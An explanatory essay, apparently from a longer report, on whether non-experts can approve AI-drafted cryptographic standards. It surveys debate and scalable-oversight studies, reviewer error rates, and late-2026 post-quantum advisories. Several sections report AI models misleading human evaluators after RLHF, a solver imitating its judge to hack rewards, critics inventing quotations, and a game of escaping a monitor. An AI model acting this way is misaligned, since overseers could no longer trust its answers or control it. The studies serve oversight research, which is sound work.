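Bowman and colleagues ran a test of this kind in which people answered questions after simply chatting with an unreliable model. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long stories that the participants didn't have time to read. The participants did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help.

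Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, later reanalysed the conversations and offered a less encouraging explanation. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it involves no real checking. The pattern doesn't prove this explanation, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. It also did not appear for the story questions.

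Recchia and colleagues then ran a larger experiment of their own, giving 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. The group with suggestions answered 73% of the questions correctly and the group without them 74%, so both would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

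The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the model. An approver who spends an afternoon reading about a draft's cryptography could easily make the same mistake.

Debate did better in two early studies, by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024). Judges answered questions about a story they could not see, while the debaters could read and quote it. In both studies, judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single consultant who defended the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues found this benefit with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues found it with AI debaters, for both human judges and weaker AI judges, and also found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

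Part of the benefit came from quotations, and Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks if the judge can read the story too. An approver can already read the whole draft but lacks the skill to evaluate it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this situation by adding tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate generally beat consultancy. But when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question alone.

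### Training for approval makes errors persuasive

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues observed a model behaving like a drafter that optimises for approval. They trained it to answer questions and write programs using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. The model learned to exploit human evaluators' weaknesses and to persuade them even when it was wrong.

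For comparison, they also rewarded the model only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. It became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often marked correct answers as "unsure". An approver swayed by how convincing an explanation is could therefore accept a flawed draft or reject a sound one.

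Having an opposing debater doesn't remove this problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers changed one side's style of argument to exploit common biases in human judgement, though both sides still had to stick to the facts of the story. The change moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it accused the right person. The uncertainty is wide, from about 3 to 14 points.

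This probably overstates the effect in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. But a developer who trains debaters to win would also select for arguments that sway judges.

### The newest results with human and AI judges

The best recent evidence that debate helps people comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as safety concerns about "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the consultancy experiment, a single copy argued for one statement.

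| What participants experienced | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant, but the changes in the other two are not. People who had read a debate were still wrong more than two times in five, compared with half the time for guessing. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

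AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss the debates. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The reverse was true in mixed panels. The panel results are a reason to choose judges with different backgrounds, and not to treat a panel's agreement as proof.

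Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker AI judge. They used programming problems and logic puzzles, which the judge could read in full. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of stronger and weaker models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two pairs.

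In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but these differences plausibly explain the results. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. That helps an approver, because a critique takes much less work to commission than a debate.

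*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a cooperative alternative to debate in which two AI advisers resolve their differences step by step. It beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. An approver who relies on a consensus also faces the risk that both advisers may share the same mistake.

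### Training a solver against a critic

Developers can also use debate during training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters practised against copies of themselves on questions about stories hidden from the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried it on difficult mathematics, where they could measure whether the judge was being fooled. One copy of a Gemini model solved a problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge's votes determined how the two copies shared the reward.

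Without the critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. It wrote comments that imitated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an automatic checker rewarded only correct answers.

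This worked only with a word limit on critiques, and Kenton and colleagues tested limits of up to 150 words. In early trials without one, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. Even with a limit, the critic rarely admitted late in training that a solution was right, although it was instructed to. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often made up quotations. An approver who uses a critic trained like this should expect objections to every draft, even a sound one, and should look up every passage the critic quotes. A short word limit could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw, such as the one Lowe needed three pages to explain.

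### What happens as the gap in ability grows

All of these methods get harder to use as the gap in ability between the AI system and its judge grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games. The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

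They then estimated how well oversight would work across a gap of 400 points in general ability if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 10.0% for finding a fault that a model had deliberately hidden in a program, 13.5% for Mafia (a game about spotting a liar), and 9.4% for a simulation in which an AI system tries to escape its monitor. The rate for debate was 51.7%, close to the 50% that a judge would score by tossing a coin.

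On the main set of questions in the debate game, judges improved as their general ability increased, but debaters did not become better at misleading them, which is encouraging. In the hidden-fault game, stronger models gained more as attackers than as reviewers, mainly because more of their faults worked, not because the faults were harder to spot. Engels and colleagues say many of those faults would have been obvious to a person, so the game provides little evidence about subtle flaws in a specification.

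### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

A more basic difficulty is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard smaller ones. The honest opponent may know that the argument contains a mistake, because its conclusion is false, but be unable to find it. The dishonest debater may not know where the mistake is either. The judge then sees a long argument in which no one can identify a mistake.

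The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches debate, says in its research agenda, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, that honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debates. It therefore does not expect, in theory, that debate will make systems approximately honest.

Something similar has happened in cryptography without anyone being dishonest. The proof for OCB2 contained a mistake that nobody found for fourteen years, so a critic of the design in 2010 could not have shown the judge which step was wrong.

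One answer is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates of this kind in which an honest side can always succeed with a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest side does exponentially more. But the written argument may be enormous. In the programming example, it would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works.

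Prover-estimator debate is designed to avoid this problem. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and defends that judgment by dividing the claim further. If her argument contains an error that neither of them can find, Bob can give its parts low probabilities, and she can't show that any particular one is unreasonable. Bob can therefore win without finding the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this on average with roughly as much computation as Alice.

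An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Arguments for the security of a design may often fail this test. Suppose such an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold. The conclusion has about a 90% chance of being right if each step has a 99.9% chance, but only a 37% chance if each step has a 99% chance. Few people could tell which of those two chances a single step has. In such cases the method rejects the argument, which is the safer mistake, but an approver who relied on the method might have to refuse sound drafts.

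An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

There is little practical evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, and truthful reasoning did not emerge. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. Their models had only about one billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so larger models might behave differently.

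### How well debate fits a security standard

None of the experiments described here used a protocol specification. Their judges read stories, detective cases, mathematics, computer programs, puzzles and general-knowledge questions. The closest material is probably Recchia and colleagues' *FindTheFlaws* collection, which contains long answers to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts have either confirmed each answer or marked exactly where it goes wrong, so researchers can see whether a judge rejected it for the right reason. Most earlier experiments recorded only the verdict. But the errors in the collection are serious enough to make the final answer wrong, and a specification has no final answer to compare with a key. The 200 corrections to mobile-phone standards that Dong and colleagues collected are closer in content, but the researchers used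 them to test single models, not debates.

Debate looks most useful when somebody has reported a flaw and somebody else denies it, as with the false attack on HAWK. An opponent who wanted to win would have had a strong reason to challenge the attack's weakest assumption first, and a non-expert can understand the result of Saarinen's calculation against it. An approver can also check whether a message includes a name, whether the standard forbids something, or whether a program recovers a secret key. The approver still needs a specialist if the debate ends in a disagreement about whether a mathematical assumption is reasonable.

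Debate offers much less support for the claim that a draft has no flaws. In theory it can settle such claims, because a perfect opponent would produce a flaw if one existed, but a real opponent may miss it. Before 2022, a debater who argued that SIKE was insecure would probably have lost, because nobody had yet published the attack that broke it. The judge could have followed every step of the debate without error and still approved a broken design.

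The UK AI Security Institute's case for debate also depends on some room for error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI system trained through debate would not sabotage research inside an AI company. The argument depends on four claims: that the system has become good at debating, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest once in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors. Security standards tolerate errors much less well than research, where a company can repeat an experiment that looks wrong. A drafter that is honest in 99 documents out of 100 could still do a great deal of damage with the other one.

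## Signing, refusing or signing with conditions

Every method of review ends with a person reading something and either noticing its flaws or missing them. Medical journals have measured how well reviewers do this by sending them papers with planted errors.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Requiring reviewers to sign their reports rather than stay anonymous made no measurable difference to how many they found.

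A larger trial at the same journal got similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, gave 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper. Training helped only slightly, and the averages for the later papers were 2.71 and 3.0. One planted error was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with under 40% of the others, so a favourable review may come from a reviewer who noticed fewer errors.

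At the rate for Schroter's first paper, an approver can expect three reviewers working independently to find only about 5.7 of the nine major errors. Each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding a given error (2.58/9) and a 71% chance of missing it, so the chance that all three miss it is 0.713³, or 36%.

Even that is probably too optimistic, because people with the same training tend to find the same errors easy and the same ones hard. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of six hard ones. One reviewer still finds 2.58 errors on average, but three together now find only 4.9, and there is a 66% chance that all three miss any given hard error. An approver would need 17 such reviewers for a 90% chance of catching it. Replacing one of the three with somebody from another field, who has a 60% chance of finding that error, would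 raise the chance that at least one of them finds it from 34% to 70%.

Security reviewers also miss many vulnerabilities. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

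None of these people were reading a security standard. A cryptographer who spends weeks on a protocol may do better than a journal reviewer who volunteers a few hours. But the researchers planted errors that they expected a competent reader to recognise, and a subtle flaw in a specification may be much harder to see.

### Approving an AI system's work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. All of these radiologists could read a mammogram without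 help, whereas an approver who cannot read the cryptography has no opinion of their own to compare with the AI system's.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better, as it is when an approver knows less than the AI drafter. But the experiments mostly measured average accuracy, and an approver may still be useful for stopping a rare disaster.

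Approvers probably become less careful with repetition. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those approvals may have been right, but someone who approves nearly everything gets little practice at finding reasons to refuse.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks requiring human approval can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight most of them require. The policies then legitimise faulty systems, because the public believes somebody is checking, and they let agencies and vendors blame whoever was supposed to check. A signature on an AI-drafted standard could have the same effect, because companies would build products on the assumption that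 a competent person had examined the text.

The usual reply is that a signature assigns responsibility. This has some value, because a named approver has a reason to commission reviews, and people who later find a flaw know whom to tell. Nobody at NIST was clearly responsible for answering the question about the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, and it went unanswered for years.

But responsibility does not give anyone the ability to find flaws, and Godlee's reviewers found no more of them when they had to sign their reviews. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that people can perform the oversight it proposes. A standards body could apply this by testing approvers on old drafts with known flaws. An approver can also answer part of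 Green's objection by writing beside the signature what they checked and whose judgement they relied on for the rest.

### What a non-expert can verify

An approver can check a good deal about how people reviewed a draft, but much less about whether they reached the right conclusion.

| Question | What a non-expert can check | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed it? | Names, employers, links to the drafter, AI models used | Whether they had the right skills for this design |
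| For how long? | Dates, hours spent, and which version they read | Whether that was long enough |
| Did anyone answer the objections? | Whether each one has a reply that the objector accepts | Who is right if they still disagree |
| Does the proof pass? | Whether the proof checker accepts it on the approver's own machine | Whether the theorem and model cover what users need |
| Does a reported attack work? | Whether a demonstration succeeds with a fresh key | Whether an attack supported only by argument is real |

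The checks in the middle column are much better at justifying a refusal than a signature. If nobody outside the drafting team has read the final version, or an objection has no reply, the approver has a good reason not to sign yet. But WPA2's handshake would have passed most of these checks, because it had named analysts, a published proof and twelve years of public scrutiny before the KRACK attacks appeared.

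### Signing or refusing outright

Signing without conditions makes the most sense when a draft changes little and uses established primitives in a familiar way. Delay also has risks, because people keep using the older design while they wait, and that design may have known flaws.

Refusing an AI-drafted document causes less delay than it used to, because the drafter can produce another version in minutes. Reviewers need longer than that to reread it, so a refusal should state exactly which problem the next version has to solve, as IETF directors must when they vote "Discuss".

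A refusal does not necessarily keep a design out of use. TLS has a public registry of the numbers that products use to identify their encryption methods. *IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS* (Salowey and Turner, 2018) opened most of that registry to any method with a publicly available specification and added a column headed "Recommended". An "N" in that column may mean that the IETF has not evaluated the method or considers it suitable only for limited uses, so a method marked "N" is not necessarily flawed. Companies can therefore connect their products using methods the IETF has not fully endorsed, but this relies on buyers knowing what the column means.

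### Labels, limits and dates

The IETF can also publish a document as Experimental, which is meant to mark it as part of a research or development effort. The label does little to limit use. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), which describes public logs of the certificates that identify websites, was an Experimental RFC. Five years later, Google's Chrome browser began requiring every newly issued public certificate to comply with Chrome's policy on these logs. This worked well, but the label would not have kept a serious design flaw from reaching the public.

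An approver can also set a stricter limit on scope. In *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (2020), Cooper, Apon and colleagues at NIST approved two signature schemes descended from Lamport's. Like his, both become insecure if a signer reuses a one-time key, so NIST called them unsuitable for general use. It intended them mainly for products that need new signatures soon, will last a long time and will be hard to change later. It also required signers to keep the keys in hardware that cannot export them. A testing laboratory can check the hardware, so this condition does not depend on every buyer reading a warning. An approver could similarly limit a novel AI-drafted protocol to products whose makers can replace it quickly.

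Review dates often achieve little. The US government reviewed DES about every five years and reaffirmed it in 1983, 1988, 1993 and 1999. The 1999 reaffirmation came a year after a machine had broken a DES message, although NIST then restricted plain DES to older systems. A stronger rule would end the approval on a fixed date unless somebody presented a new review. The IETF already does this with Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months. But companies may keep using an expired standard if they have nothing to replace it with.

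New results can also make a timetable outdated almost at once. In October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for replacing the algorithms that a quantum computer could break. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates the older public-key methods, RSA and elliptic curves, after 2030. Six weeks after approving the plan, NIST was preparing a more aggressive timetable, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). An approval should therefore name the events that trigger an early review, such as a published attack on one of the primitives.

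### Replaceable algorithms

A standard has cryptographic agility if its users can switch algorithms without redesigning the rest of the system. Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, recommended that IETF protocols label each algorithm with an identifier, so that a new algorithm can replace an old one when it weakens. Interest has grown since then, and ANSI's *Preparing for Quantum* (2026) invited views on coordinating agility standards across industries.

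The switch still has to be practical. NSA (2026) warns that the algorithms a device uses to check its own firmware may be hard to update during its lifetime, and asks for enough spare memory and processing power to run future algorithms. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, suggests that customers ask a vendor to demonstrate the change before they buy. If the change would require replacing the circuit board, the customer can still choose another product. A non-expert approver can ask for the same demonstration.

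Even a planned change can take decades. Hurst's example is DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to domain name records. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and nearly seventeen years later NIST still finds federal domains without signatures.

Agility also adds complexity. If two devices support several algorithms, an attacker may trick them into choosing the weakest, as in the Logjam attack on TLS. *WireGuard* (Donenfeld, 2017) describes a private-network protocol that leaves agility out for this reason. The protocol has one fixed set of algorithms, and if one of them fails, everyone has to update. That may be safer for software that its makers can update within days, but it is a poor choice for a device that will stay inside a wall for twenty years.

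Neither approach protects against a flaw in the protocol itself, such as the missing name in the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

### Hybrids

A hybrid combines two algorithms so that an attacker has to break both. For key agreement, two computers produce one shared secret with an elliptic curve and another with a post-quantum method such as ML-KEM, then mix them into a single key. If the mixing is sound, the key stays secret as long as at least one of the methods remains unbroken.

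SIKE shows why this is useful. In 2019, Cloudflare and Google tested a hybrid of SIKE and an elliptic curve on real web connections (Kwiatkowski and Valenta, *The TLS Post-Quantum Experiment*, 2019). Researchers broke SIKE three years later, but anyone who had recorded that traffic would still have had to break the elliptic curve to read it, so the people running the experiment did not have to predict which method would fail.

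A hybrid key exchange sends little extra data. ML-KEM's middle version requires the first computer to send 1,184 bytes, and the common elliptic curve X25519 adds 32, or less than 3%. Hybrid signatures are more awkward, because software has to decide what to do when one signature is valid and the other is not.

### The IETF dispute over ML-KEM alone

Both sides of the IETF dispute over ML-KEM in TLS accept that a properly built hybrid is secure. They disagree about whether the IETF should also publish a standard for using ML-KEM on its own.

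Supporters have practical reasons for wanting the option. The NSA's algorithm list for national security systems includes ML-KEM on its own, not in a hybrid, and the agency's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* expresses confidence in its chosen algorithms and warns that hybrids add complexity. A large quantum computer would make a hybrid's elliptic curve useless, so organisations that adopt hybrids now may have to migrate again to remove it. Nobody would have to use the option, and a public specification would help products that use it work together.

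Opponents reply that ML-KEM is younger and its software has been tested for less time, while the elliptic curve is already in nearly every product and keeping it adds almost no overhead. Bernstein, the most persistent of them, has written a long series of posts on cr.yp.to, up to *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026). In one, he asks whether an attacker could buy the standardisation of weakened cryptography. The French cybersecurity agency also favoured hybrids in *ANSSI views on the Post-Quantum Cryptography transition* (2022). An RFC also influences buyers, even if its registry entry is marked "N".

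For an approver who cannot judge lattices, the opponents have the better argument about the default. A hybrid adds a small, known overhead, while the chance of a future attack on ML-KEM is unknown, and Anthropic's lattice result has made many people less confident in ML-KEM. An approver could still reasonably accept the IETF publishing the other option for organisations with special requirements, provided the document states plainly who it is for.

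### December 2026: a warning without the details

In December 2026, people who run encrypted systems had to decide whether to act on an expert warning they could not check. On 2 December the NSA advised operators of national security systems, such as military and classified networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and called this "a significant threat" alongside quantum computing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US agencies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the guidance, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026).

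Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, posed no immediate threat to the public, and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods, or the exact dates of the discoveries.

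So operators had to take it on trust that the weaknesses were real, that the new standards did not share them, and that there was time for an orderly change. They had some reason to believe this. Two competitors had reached similar conclusions, and both were bringing forward their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027, which will take money and effort. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery. But most of the companies and agencies that repeated the warning may have learned of it from the same briefings, so their statements should not count as independent evidence.

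Other experts tried to work out the missing names. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026) concluded from this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the widely used 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst was less sure, because the NSA had already specified P-384 and 3072-bit RSA in earlier guidance, so the new list might have looked the same without any discovery. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure.

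Hurst and Garrett are right that very little can be concluded from the list alone. As further evidence, Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. An operator cannot check that source.

If Valsorda is right, two results within three days raised doubts about both halves of the most common hybrid. Anthropic's published result lowered long-term confidence in ML-KEM's lattices, and the secret one may weaken X25519, a 256-bit curve. Neither half has a known practical attack, and few people would have guessed in November which half would look worse by Christmas. Supporters of ML-KEM alone could still argue that the curve is no longer worth including. The NSA's guidance now also refers operators who need a hybrid to an IETF specification, a change Valsorda describes as a reversal of its earlier advice.

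### What operators could check

Operators could list which algorithms each of their systems used, check whether their connections already supported a hybrid, and ask vendors for a working update. Hurst and Valsorda disagreed about the curves but gave much the same advice, starting with hybrid key agreement for anything that must stay secret for years. Someone may be recording today's traffic to decrypt later, and a future upgrade cannot protect that recording. Moving to a hybrid makes sense whether the undisclosed weakness is serious or slight, so an operator can decide to do it without knowing what the weakness is.

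How fast to move depends much more on the missing facts. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA has secrets to protect for 75 years or more, while most people do not care who reads their shopping history by then. Hurst reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its existing timetable, under which organisations with high-value data or critical systems should finish their most important work by the start of 2031. It still recommends a measured approach for most others.

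### The case against the announcement

CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* points out that operators had little basis for an independent assessment without the names of the affected algorithms. NIST did not provide that basis. In its statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian notes that this research appears to be the published lattice work, not the secret findings.

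People speculated instead. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, then backed off and advised them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes rumours that banks might be vulnerable within days. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin fell sharply and that a US official ended up assuring the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

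A hurried migration can itself do damage. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) contrasts the NSA's call to act "immediately" with a list of steps that would take months or years, some of which must be done in order. For instance, an operator cannot issue new certificates before setting up the authority that signs them. Only 16 post-quantum products had the required federal certification in September. The institute advises starting immediately but not rushing to finish.

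Critics also distrusted the NSA, which had supplied the constants for Dual_EC_DRBG. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the agency had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules giving it a "first look" at future findings.

The companies had a serious reason for secrecy, since even the name of an algorithm might tell attackers where to look. The index of Bernstein's posts on cr.yp.to lists a 2017 case study of how quickly people can develop an attack from a partial disclosure. But the companies also warned that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too. If others are close to the same discovery, secrecy may give defenders only a little time, and they have to use it without knowing what to fix first.

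Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak publicly. Anthropic had done something similar when it showed its lattice result to CIRG's panel before publication. By 7 December, no independent panel had published an assessment of the secret findings.
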